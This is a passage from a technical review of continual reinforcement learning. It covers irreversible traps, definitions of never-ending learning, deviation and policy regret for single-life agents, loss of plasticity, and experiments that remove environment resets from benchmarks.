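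The classes of environment are also less informative when states never recur. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so every action is technically irreversible and the diameter is infinite. The world may still contain no traps, because an irreversible action need not lower the best average reward the agent can achieve.

A small agent also has a problem with rare dangers. With a step size of 0.2, an observation from 100 steps ago has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ in the current estimate. That is fine for electricity prices, but suppose the observation was a warning sign in front of a pit, and the agent will meet the same sign once more in a million steps. Under the average-reward objective, that memory is extremely valuable because failing to recall it could lose the agent all future reward, yet an agent that keeps whatever has been useful lately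 would discard it.

### Never stopping, relative to what?

Before defining an agent that never stops learning, Abel and colleagues need to define stopping. They model an agent as a rule that assigns a probability to each action after any history of actions and observations. The designer picks a set of simpler behaviors, called a basis. For the price predictor, the basis could be all constant predictions, such as "always 10" or "always 15". One can then describe the tracking agent as switching among them.

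An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some history that can occur, it acts like one member of the basis forever. A continual learning agent is one that never reaches the basis. A problem is continual if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

Whether an agent ever stops learning depends on the basis. An agent that always predicts yesterday's price never stops learning if the basis contains only constant predictions, but it has nothing left to learn if the basis includes the rule "predict yesterday's price". Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem becomes an ordinary one under some other choice of basis. They reply that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice the hardware and the design of the program supply it. For a neural network, a natural basis is the set of all possible parameter values.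 This is a good answer for an engineer, who knows which numbers the program changes, but it means that "never stops learning" describes an agent together with a way of dividing it into a policy and a learning rule.

The same choice of basis underlies a disagreement in the Sequoia Capital interview. Sutton says that language models don't learn while people use them, because their weights (parameters) never change. Huang objects that they store memories about her and learn from the text of the conversation. The model has stopped switching if the basis is the set of all weight settings, but it keeps switching if the basis is the set of fixed replies to the latest message.

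Many deployed systems face a problem that keeps changing. Sutton's examples include an assistant that has to find out what its user wants, and Kumar and colleagues describe a system that detects credit card fraud while criminals change their methods. They also describe a common workaround, which is to train a new network from scratch every month on the previous 12 months of data. The network doesn't learn between updates, so the system adapts only when engineers replace it. Kumar and colleagues consider this wasteful because each new network discards the computation used to train the last one and can't build up skills that take more than a year to learn.

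Abel and colleagues' model of an environment allows permanent damage, since the world's response can depend in any way on what has happened before. But their definition of a continual problem nearly excludes worlds in which the best agents might not survive. Suppose that even the best agents run a small risk of destruction, after which they earn no reward whatever they do. If one of these agents is changed so that it repeats a single simple behavior forever after being destroyed, its score stays the same, so it is still among the best. But because it can now settle on one behavior, it counts as having reached the basis, and the problem is no longer continual. This assumes that the designer allows agents to switch behaviors in any way they like. A continual problem can therefore contain a trap only if the best agents are certain to avoid it. Abel and colleagues mention that the definition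 could be varied, and it would be less strict if an agent counted as having stopped only when it stops with probability 1.

### Regret that never goes away

Kumar and colleagues build the agent's limits into the objective, which is to earn the highest average reward possible with a limited amount of computation per step. For analysis, they replace the computation limit with a limit on information: everything the agent carries from one step to the next may contain at most $C$ bits.

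In their simplest example, the agent sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of the next bit. The next bit differs from the current one with a fixed probability $p$, which the agent doesn't know. If all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, an agent that knows $p$ is right 75% of the time on average. An agent with enough memory can estimate $p$ from how often the bit has changed, so it eventually reaches the same accuracy.

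According to Kumar and colleagues, the best an agent with one bit of memory can do is store the latest observation and always bet the same way, either on a flip or on no flip. With all values of $p$ equally likely, that is right half the time. A one-bit agent that always predicts 1, except right after it has correctly predicted a 1, does slightly better and is right 54% of the time. The paper's conclusion still holds, because no use of a single bit reaches 75%, so the agent's regret grows in proportion to time even though $p$ never changes.

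The regret of a permanently broken robot grows in the same way, but for a different reason. If the one-bit agent gets more memory after a million steps, it can learn $p$ and from then on earn as much per step as any agent could. More memory wouldn't help the broken robot. Regret that keeps growing therefore doesn't by itself show whether a learner is in a trap or too small.

In the general model, the next observation can depend on the whole history, so the world may contain traps, and their effect is included in the average reward from the start. Because $C$ is a constant, nothing that happens in the world can shrink the agent's memory or slow its processor, which makes it safer than a real agent. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, the agent only predicts observations that it can't influence, so it can't do lasting harm either.

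Kumar and colleagues do assume a form of recoverability in one theorem, which concerns when it is natural to treat the world as a fixed Markov decision process with unknown probabilities, which an agent could finish learning. They assume that an agent acting at random will, with probability 1, return infinitely often to the first state it observed. The breakable robot violates this assumption because random actions eventually break it. The assumption supports the traditional picture in which learning ends, and their wider theory of endless learning doesn't need it.

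Average reward ignores early losses, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a "late bloomer", an agent that takes one useless action for its first 10,000 steps and then behaves perfectly, still does worse when capacity is limited. To count the steps, it needs 10,000 internal states that it can never use again, because returning to one would make it repeat the useless action. If more capacity always brings more reward, an agent that put those states to use would earn a higher average.

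The argument works under that assumption, but the penalty is tiny. An agent with 100 bits of memory has about $10^{30}$ internal states, and 10,000 is a negligible share of them. The penalty also depends on wasted memory, not on damage, and the robot that wrecks a machine on its first day needs hardly any extra states to do so.

### An agent built into its world

Kumar and colleagues let the designer decide how small the agent is. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit on the agent's size from the fact that the agent is part of its world. The world in this paper is a kind of computer that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own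 color and those of its eight neighbors.

The agent is a program running in a finite part of the grid. Some cells hold its inputs, some hold its outputs, and others hold its inner state, which corresponds to the parameters of a network. The grid is always larger than the agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that an agent larger than its world could hold an exact model of it, but if the agent is inside the world, that model would have to include a complete model of the agent itself.

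Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective that they call interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. Interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behavior}) - K(\text{future behavior} \mid \text{past behavior})$$

where behavior includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that outputs 0 forever scores about zero, because its future is simple. So does one whose inputs and outputs are all random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but follows from experience.

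They suggest that this measures an agent's capability for continual adaptation, but call the suggestion speculative. A tape recorder can score very high without adapting to anything. Suppose it stores a million random bits and then plays them back while its input stays constant. Its future output takes a million bits to describe from scratch, but almost none given its past.

The shortest program can't be computed in general, so in practice Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors. They compare a frozen predictor with one that keeps learning, and reward the agent for behavior that the learning predictor predicts better. They prove that an agent that stops learning does worse on this objective, whatever its capacity. For the predictor, this is true almost by definition, because once it stops learning, the two sets of errors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem gives researchers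 a task that always rewards continued learning, but it isn't evidence that ordinary tasks do the same.

In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, there is no outside world, so the agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It plans 10 steps ahead. A policy made of several linear layers produced slowly changing waves and sustained its interactivity. Adding layers raised the score a lot, while widening them helped only slightly. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. The researchers caution that their training method can be unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference.

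An agent inside its world ought to be vulnerable to it. A key proposition, however, assumes that after some number of steps $k$, the agent's inner state depends only on what it was before and on the input cells. In the proposition, the cells that can affect the inner state within $k$ steps, written $b^k(\Theta)$, are exactly the input cells $X$:

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

They use this condition to derive the usual reinforcement learning setup, in which an agent with a memory receives partial observations of its environment.

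What the condition implies about damage depends on what counts as an input. If only sensors count, everything that affects the agent's memory must come through them, so nothing outside can damage the memory directly. If every cell bordering the memory counts, the condition is easier to meet, and a stray pattern from the grid can overwrite the memory. But the theory then treats the damage as an observation and the loss of the agent's knowledge as an ordinary update of its inner state, so it doesn't distinguish damage from learning.

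*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents "dualistic" if they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in fixed ways. Lewandowski and colleagues put the agent into the grid, but this condition restores the fixed interactions. Their objective does give an agent some reason to survive, because an agent that falls silent behaves simply and scores low. That reason extends only as far as the agent plans ahead, and it favors staying complex over avoiding a loss of reward.

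### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The collapse of the ReLU network resembles a more general problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues documented it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training networks on long series of tasks, such as distinguishing one pair of image categories after another. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023 in agents that cycled through Atari games.

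Even if every change in the environment can be reversed, an agent can learn its way into a state that its own learning rule can't leave. This is a serious difficulty for the big world view, which requires agents to learn forever. In one known mechanism, a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input. Standard training then doesn't correct its incoming weights, so the unit may stay at zero permanently.

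Linear networks avoid the problem, as Lewandowski and colleagues note, but they can represent only linear functions. Dohare and colleagues instead proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. With these resets, their networks went on learning. The agent can perform the resets itself, without an outside intervention such as replacing a broken robot.

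Algorithms that erase idle units carry a risk in a world with traps. A unit that responds only to a rare danger is hardly ever active, so the algorithm could treat it as idle and erase it. In most benchmarks the agent would relearn what it lost the next time the situation came up, but a robot that has forgotten what a pit looks like may fall into one and have no chance to relearn.

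## How can a single unrepeatable life be evaluated without an optimal policy?

An agent that never stops learning never produces a finished policy to test, so its designer has to judge it by what it does during its only life. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's standard tools are unsuited to this and proposes a measure called deviation regret. The measure doesn't require an optimal policy or a return to earlier states, but it gives very little weight to permanent losses.

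### Four foundations

Elelimy and colleagues object to four habits of reinforcement learning research:

- Researchers model the world as a Markov decision process.
- They want learning to produce what the paper calls "atemporal artifacts", such as an optimal policy or a table of values that stays valid forever.
- They evaluate agents by the expected sum of rewards.
- They mostly test agents in episodic benchmarks.

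An earlier draft by Michael Bowling and Esraa Elelimy named optimal policies as the second habit. The journal version widens that habit to include any fixed product of learning and adds an experiment. In both versions, the four habits support one another, because a researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists, assumptions that make it learnable, and benchmarks that satisfy those assumptions.

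The objection to Markov decision processes is mainly to the ergodicity assumptions that come with them, such as the assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other. These hold in Go, where an agent can return to any position by replaying the same moves in a new game. Elelimy and colleagues consider them unrealistic outside such games, because a person who has read a sentence, for example, cannot return to the state they were in before reading it.

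That example is weaker than it seems, since someone who can't return to an earlier state may still have lost nothing. A better argument is that if the world has separate regions, a high average reward may only show that the agent was lucky enough to end up in a good one. Elelimy and colleagues also write that continual learning is unnecessary in their examples of ergodic problems. This is true of Go, but not of ergodic problems in general. For example, the small agent that predicts electricity prices does best by adapting forever, even though the same two seasons keep returning.

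### Environments that remember everything

Elelimy and colleagues replace the Markov decision process with a history process, which is close to the model that Abel and colleagues use. In a history process, the probabilities of the agent's next action and of the next observation can both depend on the full history of actions and observations. Past events can have permanent effects, situations need not recur, and the agent may be unable to return to where it was, so a history process can contain any trap.

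No real agent can store its whole history, so the agent is divided into three parts. A state representation compresses the history into one of finitely many internal states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each internal state. A learning rule, written $\sigma$, uses the history to pick the policy for the next step.

This generality limits what can be proved. *Position*, which adopts the same model, notes that standard convergence results depend on the Markov property and that researchers would have to work out which of them hold without it. With so few assumptions, no theory can guarantee that an agent will receive high reward. Elelimy and colleagues therefore look for statements they can make after the fact. They borrow the idea from adversarial bandit theory, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs need not follow any pattern. Such a learner can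 still be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single option in hindsight.

### Deviation regret

*Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general form of this idea, called hindsight rationality, for games played many times. A deviation is a fixed rule for changing one's play. A driver who gets route recommendations could deviate by ignoring them at a particular intersection, or by ignoring them for the rest of the trip after reaching a certain part of town. A player is rational in hindsight if no deviation in a given set would have raised its average payoff against what the others actually played.

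In that setting, each round starts the game afresh. A single life has no rounds, so Elelimy and colleagues treat every step as the start of a new world. If $e$ is the environment and $h$ the history so far, the rest of the agent's life takes place in the environment

$$e_h(h', a) = e(h \cdot h', a)$$

where $h \cdot h'$ is the old history followed by the new one. An agent that lives for a million steps passes through a million such worlds. For a deviation $\phi$ and an agent $\lambda$ with learning rule $\sigma$, the deviation regret after $T$ steps is

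$$\rho_T(\phi,\lambda,e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \sigma, h_{t-1}\right]\right)$$

Its parts have the following meanings:

- $h_{t-1}$ is the history that the agent actually reached before step $t$. Both expectations start from it, so the rewards before that point cancel.
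- The first expectation is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps if the deviation changes every policy that the learning rule picks.
- The second is the same quantity without the change.
- The discount $\gamma^{\,i-t}$ starts again at every step, so late worlds count as much as early ones.
- The sum divided by $T$ averages the difference over all the worlds in the agent's life.

Positive deviation regret means the agent would have gained by deviating. The goal is for this regret to approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set. In the simplest set, each deviation replaces the agent's policy with one fixed policy throughout. An agent that has to do as well as every fixed policy, in an environment that may change in any way, must keep learning.

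The horizon $H$ determines whether the measure counts an action's delayed harm. With $H = 1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary regret of online learning theory, divided by $T$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe how an agent can do badly while keeping that regret near zero. It finds an action that makes the next step equally bad whatever it does then, and repeats that action forever, so no other choice would have been better at any single step. A longer horizon includes the harm. Suppose the action removes a reward of 1 at the following step. With $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, avoiding the action would gain 0.99 in every world, so the deviation regret stays at 0.99.

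### Estimating it from one life

The agent's own rewards give an estimate of its return. The return under the deviation is harder, because the agent never followed it. Elelimy and colleagues use importance sampling, which reweights what did happen. They multiply the return of each window of $H$ steps by

$$W_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\frac{\text{probability of } a_i \text{ under the deviation}}{\text{probability of } a_i \text{ under the agent's policy}}$$

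Suppose a robot works safely with probability 0.9 and fast with probability 0.1 at each step, and the deviation is to work safely every time. A 10-step window counts only if every step was safe. About 35% of windows meet this condition, and each gets a weight of 2.87. With 100-step windows, only about one in 38,000 counts.

They prove that for a finite $H$ the estimate approaches the true deviation regret if the agent takes every action with probability at least $c$ at every step, for some fixed $c > 0$. Their proof treats each window's error as unpredictable from the earlier ones, which isn't true when windows overlap. Splitting the windows into $H$ groups, with no overlaps within a group, repairs the argument. The weights can be as large as $c^{-H}$, or 10 billion for $c = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, so the estimate may take extremely long to converge.

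The condition on $c$ is a serious problem for an agent that can be destroyed. The robot that can break permanently would have to keep working fast occasionally to collect the data that justify the estimate, and working fast eventually breaks it.

Elelimy and colleagues turned a simulated swimming robot into a continuing task and trained it with PPO for 50 million steps. All 10 runs learned for a while, then failed within about 20 million steps. The researchers used saved copies of each agent's own network as deviations. After the failure, the best saved copy almost always earned more than the agent did from the same point. A falling average reward would also have revealed the failure, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent's network could represent a better policy. The paper doesn't explain how they sampled these alternative returns. The obvious way is to restore the simulator to a saved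 state, which isn't possible for a robot with only one life.

The paper shows how to measure deviation regret and shows that a common algorithm fails to keep it low. It doesn't provide an algorithm guaranteed to bring deviation regret to zero.

### Policy regret

Deviation regret asks how the agent could have done better from where it was. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined, asks how it would have done if it had behaved differently from the first step, with the environment reacting to that other behavior. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$, which may depend on all the actions so far. Compared with always taking the best single action $y$, the policy regret is

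$$\max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(y,\dots,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary regret uses $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)$ in the first sum, so it keeps the agent's real past and changes only the current action.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best plan can have high ordinary regret. In its example, repeating the same action earns 1/2 per step. Switching after a run of identical actions earns 1, but the step after any switch earns 0. Steady repetition is the best plan, yet its ordinary regret is 1/2 at every step, because switching would have earned 1/2 more at that step. Deviation regret largely avoids this conflict. With $\gamma = 0.99$, switching permanently to another action gains 1/2 now and loses $0.99 \times 1/2$ at the next step, so the regret is only 0.005.

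In this example, the effects of an action wear off within two steps. When they never wear off, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this using a problem that is essentially the two doors that lock behind the agent. Every later loss depends only on the first action, so ordinary regret is zero while policy regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Their positive result assumes that rewards are unaffected by actions before the last $m$. The learner can then hold each action for a block of steps much longer than $m$ and judge it by the block's average reward. With $m = 10$ and blocks of 100 steps, at most a tenth of the rewards reflect the previous block's action. When the learner chooses among a finite number of actions, this gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. They compare the assumption to one in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments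 with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), which requires that the agent can recover quickly from mistakes.

Later work has still had to limit the opponent's memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that efficient learning is impossible against an opponent with unlimited memory. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow more flexible opponents but show that their recall of the past must still be imperfect. Limiting how many rounds opponents look back isn't enough, since players can carry old events forward in their recent actions. For example, an opponent that punishes whenever it punished in the previous round looks back only one round, but once it starts punishing, it never stops. Liu and colleagues therefore assume in their algorithms that the influence of old events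 fades exponentially.

Policy regret thus counts permanent damage in full, but learners can guarantee a low value only where such damage can't occur.

### Behind the wrong door

Suppose an agent goes through the wrong one of two doors at step 1. The choice itself brings no reward. From step 2 on, the good room gives 1 per step and the bad room gives nothing. Take the deviation of choosing the other door. In the first world, it would have earned $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$, while the agent earns 0. In every later world, the door has already locked, so both returns are 0. The deviation regret is therefore

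$$\rho_T = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\gamma - \gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the agent is charged about 99 at the first step and nothing afterwards:

| Steps | Reward lost against the other door | Total charge | Average deviation regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 99 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 99 | 0.000099 |

The loss grows without limit while the deviation regret goes to zero, because deviation regret is defined to compare returns only from histories that the agent has reached.

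If the agent tosses a coin to choose, the regret for that choice is half as large and doesn't depend on how the coin lands, because the formula uses the expected return before the toss. Two copies of this agent, one in each room, have the same deviation regret for the rest of their lives. The measure excludes luck, as its designers intended, but as a result it also doesn't reflect the difference between the two rooms.

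Elelimy and colleagues imagine an agent whose uninformed first action decides whether it will spend its life playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always picks rock, or Go against a strong player. An agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors has a higher expected return than even an excellent learner that ends up with Go. They argue that ranking agents by one blind choice makes little sense. Deviation regret is meant to judge whether an agent adapts well to the world it is in. They accept that it doesn't rank agents, since different agents face different worlds.

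Elelimy and colleagues also respond to the complaint that an agent can't know what would have happened if it had deviated from the start. Policy regret requires knowing that outcome, but their measure doesn't. An agent in the bad room, for example, has no data about the other room. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues had written that ordinary regret "does not admit any natural interpretation" when the environment reacts to the agent. Elelimy and colleagues answer that their measure has a clear interpretation, which is how much the agent would prefer to have deviated in the worlds it actually found itself in.

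Their main illustration has two states. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the starting state and 1 in the other, and each switch between them gives a reward of $-10$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, an agent that has left the starting state does best to stay where it is, because switching back is worth $-10 + 4/2 = -8$ and staying is worth 2. They ask whether it makes sense to keep comparing this agent with one that never left. But this agent can still return, and for any $\gamma$ above 11/12 it should. The example supports judging a short-sighted agent by short-sighted standards, but it doesn't settle how to judge an agent that has no way back.

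Another objection is that the measure rewards agents for reaching a place where no learning is possible. Elelimy and colleagues suggest letting the horizon $H$ grow, but more slowly than the agent's lifetime $T$. This helps if leaving the place takes a long time. An agent that needs 500 steps to walk out of a bad room gains nothing from doing so within a horizon of $H = 100$. With $H = 1{,}000$ and little discounting, walking out is better in every world, and the regret persists until the agent leaves. The growing horizon changes little for a locked room, because even without discounting the room adds at most $H - 1$ to the regret, and $H/T$ still goes to zero. They write that if no deviation would help, the agent is doing the best it can in the world it found itself in.

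### What irreversible harm would require

That reply is convincing when the doors look the same, since nobody can blame an agent for a blind choice. But the formula doesn't account for what the agent could have known. If the agent had gone in despite a warning sign on the door, the charge would still be 99 and would fade just as fast.

A robot that has broken can have lower deviation regret than one that still works. Suppose one robot always works fast, earning 2 per step, and breaks permanently after 100 steps. A second works safely for 1 per step but stands idle on 1% of its steps, chosen at random. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a long horizon, the deviation of always working safely has an expected return of 1,000. The fast robot's expected return is 182 while it still works, so its regret is 818 in each of 100 worlds and zero after that. The second robot's regret is 10 in every world. Averaged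 over a million steps, deviation regret is 0.08 for the broken robot and 10 for the working one.

Elelimy and colleagues would rightly object to ranking the robots this way. But *Position* recommends evaluating agents by deviation regret partly because irreversible failures and shutdowns violate the assumptions behind average reward, which "may obscure meaningful differences between agents". Here the broken robot's average reward is 0 and the idler's is 0.99, so the difference is clear.

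Earlier work on history-based environments found the same division. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that repeatedly draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. On the histories the agent reaches, its expected shortfall from the best possible discounted value goes to zero, even in environments with traps. The paper has to assume recoverability to show that the agent's regret from the start grows more slowly than time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that meet a strong version of the first of these standards. It proves that, under one further assumption about the environment, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens to such an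 agent or becomes inaccessible to it. The theorem doesn't cover every agent with low deviation regret, but it shows that a demanding standard of this type can itself lead an agent toward ruin.

One could try to make the formula account for irreversible harm by removing the discounting and extending the horizon to cover the rest of the agent's life. It would then count the full loss of $T - 1$ from choosing the wrong door. But the importance weights could be as large as $c^{-T}$, and the life contains only one window that starts before the choice. One could also report the average together with its largest single term, which would be 818 for the broken robot and 10 for the idler. That term is also hard to estimate, because a single life may offer only one sample of the decision that matters. Deviation regret can be measured from one life because it averages over many worlds, but this averaging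 also makes one catastrophe disappear from the result.

The missing information has to come from outside that life. Plaut and colleagues get it from a mentor and compare the agent with that mentor from the start. A designer could use such a comparison for the few irreversible decisions and deviation regret for the many reversible ones. But someone would first have to know which decisions are irreversible, and a history process doesn't provide that information.

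## What happens in experiments when the resets are removed?

Most benchmarks reset the agent thousands of times, so most published results come from agents whose mistakes were soon undone. Performance often drops sharply when researchers remove the resets. But nearly all of these experiments use environments where no damage is permanent, so they mainly measure how badly agents get stuck in states they could leave.

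### Resets built into benchmarks

In Hopper, a standard test, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the robot falls or tilts too far, and the simulator then instantly stands it up again at the starting point. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) separates resets after a time limit, which move a working robot to a familiar position, from resets after a fall, which rescue a robot that can't get up.

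Testing often adds more resets, because researchers pause training, run the current policy several times from a fresh start, and don't let the agent learn from those runs. A robot that learns in one continuous run, without resets, can't be tested this way.

Researchers also rely on resets when they compare complete runs to choose an algorithm's settings, such as its step size. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu) ran each algorithm ten times per task for 3 million steps. Its learning curves are for the settings that earned the most reward over the last 10,000 steps. Repeating runs is a sound way to measure an algorithm, since a single run may be lucky, but using the results of complete runs to choose settings gives the agent extra chances.

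A researcher choosing how often the breakable robot should work fast, with a 1% risk of breaking at each fast step, might test 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of steps on ten robots each, for a million steps. Even at 0.1%, a robot has only about one chance in 20,000 of surviving. All 40 robots that ever work fast will almost certainly break, so the researcher picks 0%. The published curve then shows a robot that was careful from its first step, although it learned nothing about the danger in its own lifetime. Meinert and colleagues rule out such tuning for the agents they have in mind.

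### Making resets rare

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much agents depend on frequent resets. Benchmarks typically reset the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of activity. They lengthened the interval from 1,000 to 200,000 steps for two simulated agents, a cheetah learning to run and a fish learning to reach a target. Both used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for doing its task.

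The cheetah and the fish both did much worse without resets. This is surprising for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and has no need to go back. Sharma and colleagues blame the learning rule, which estimates the value of each step from the estimate for the next one, so errors can build up over a very long chain. Treating every 1,000th step as if nothing came after it largely solved the problem for the cheetah but didn't help the fish, which has to swim away from the target before it can practice reaching it again. Pardo and colleagues had advised against treating time limits this way because it ignores the reward the agent could still earn.

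Their benchmark, EARL, has six tasks with a reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On a real robot, that would correspond to a person stepping in every few hours or days. An agent that gets stuck has to free itself or wait. For three of the tasks, the agent also receives 10 to 24 demonstrations, some of doing the task and some of undoing it. The table gives the final scores on those tasks, from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs and measured in separate test episodes:

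| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternates between doing and undoing the task, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Works through a curriculum of goals, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary SAC, a reset every 200 to 300 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So agents can learn to set up their own practice, but not reliably. In the peg task, the peg stayed stuck around the goal box. When the methods with rare resets did work, their policies were less sensitive to the starting position. Sharma and colleagues tested the mug policies from positions all over the table, and the score of the agent trained with frequent resets fell by 37%. The scores of the two agents trained with rare resets fell by 14% and 2%, presumably because those agents had already had to cope with odd positions.

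The door task also shows that an agent with a better final policy doesn't necessarily earn more reward during training. The ordinary agent scored 0 in the test episodes and the alternating agent scored 1, but over the whole of training they earned about the same reward per step, 0.37 and 0.33. The reward is for a closed door, so the ordinary agent has no reason to open one that is already shut, while the alternating agent keeps opening it to practice. If the training period is the agent's whole life, that practice helps only if it leads to more reward before the period ends.

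### One attempt, with a past

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a single attempt at a task that differed from what they had trained on. Depending on the task, a mug started in a new place, wind pushed a moving point off course, hurdles blocked a running cheetah, or a kitchen robot had to close two doors in a row after learning to close each one separately. The attempt had no resets, and an agent failed if it hadn't finished after 200,000 steps.

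Before its single life, each of these agents had trained over many ordinary episodes, with resets between them. It began the single life with the policy and value function from that training, along with the last 50,000 transitions.

Simply continuing to train with SAC often failed. Once an agent drifted into unfamiliar states, its value estimates there were unreliable and could lead it further astray. Chen and colleagues' own method, QWALE, draws the agent back toward familiar ground. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $q(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the earlier data, giving more weight to earlier states with high estimated value. The agent then receives a modified reward:

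$$r'(s) = r(s) - \log\big(1 - q(s)\big)$$

The second term is large in states that resemble valuable ones from the past. Out of ten attempts at each task, the numbers of successes were:

| Method | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SAC training | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| SAC with a bonus for novelty | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The novelty bonus did no better than plain SAC, and on two tasks it did worse, so these agents needed direction more than extra exploration. A pull toward familiar states might also keep an agent away from unknown dangers, but the experiments can't test that because their tasks contain no traps. Chen and colleagues modified the cheetah so that it could get back on its feet after flipping over.

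### No resets at all

*An Empirical Study* tested four deep learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on five simulated robot tasks without any resets. The tasks had to be weakly communicating, which ruled out Hopper because a fallen hopper can't stand up. The researchers included the ant-shaped robot after widening the range of its leg joints so that it could recover from flipping over. If an agent gets stuck, its run continues with low rewards.

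On three of the five tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. The researchers then added random resets, with a probability of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% per step, and compared the final rewards. The table shows how much higher the reward was with resets, counting from the level of an agent that acts at random:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim forward | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
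| Stand up from lying down | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Walk on four legs | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Push an object to a target | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

The fifth task, reaching a target with an arm, gave gains of 1% to 5% for three algorithms and no meaningful figure for DDPG. The gains on all five tasks somewhat overstate the benefit of resets, because each one uses the best of the three reset rates, but the larger gains are far too big for that to explain.

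Resets helped with two nearly opposite problems. In one run of the standing task, the robot stayed in a small, low-reward region for a long time, and random resets would have moved it out. The swimmer instead drifted too far. One of its inputs, the angle of its front tip, has no upper or lower limit, and it reached −50 radians, or about eight full turns, over the first million steps of a run without resets. The swimmer's body was in an ordinary position, but its network kept receiving values it had never received before.

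The researchers confirmed this by converting the angles to a range of one full turn. This doesn't change the physics or add resets, yet three of the algorithms improved by 347% to 1,608%. Much of the drop in performance that had seemed to come from removing resets therefore came from a poor description of the state.

### Falling for a price

For robots that can't get up after a fall, both recent studies keep the automatic reset but penalize the agent for it. The agent's behavior then depends on the size of the penalty, as it does when a robot can break and the agent is penalized for replacing it.

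Farrahi and Mahmood trained an agent on Hopper with its usual reward, which consists mostly of the robot's forward speed and 1 point per step for staying upright. The task never ended and resets carried no penalty, so the agent learned to dive forward, fall, be reset upright and dive again, which was faster than hopping. Pardo and colleagues' hopper had thrown itself forward only at the end of each episode, whereas this one did so repeatedly. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant point and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, the robot hopped as well as one trained in episodes.

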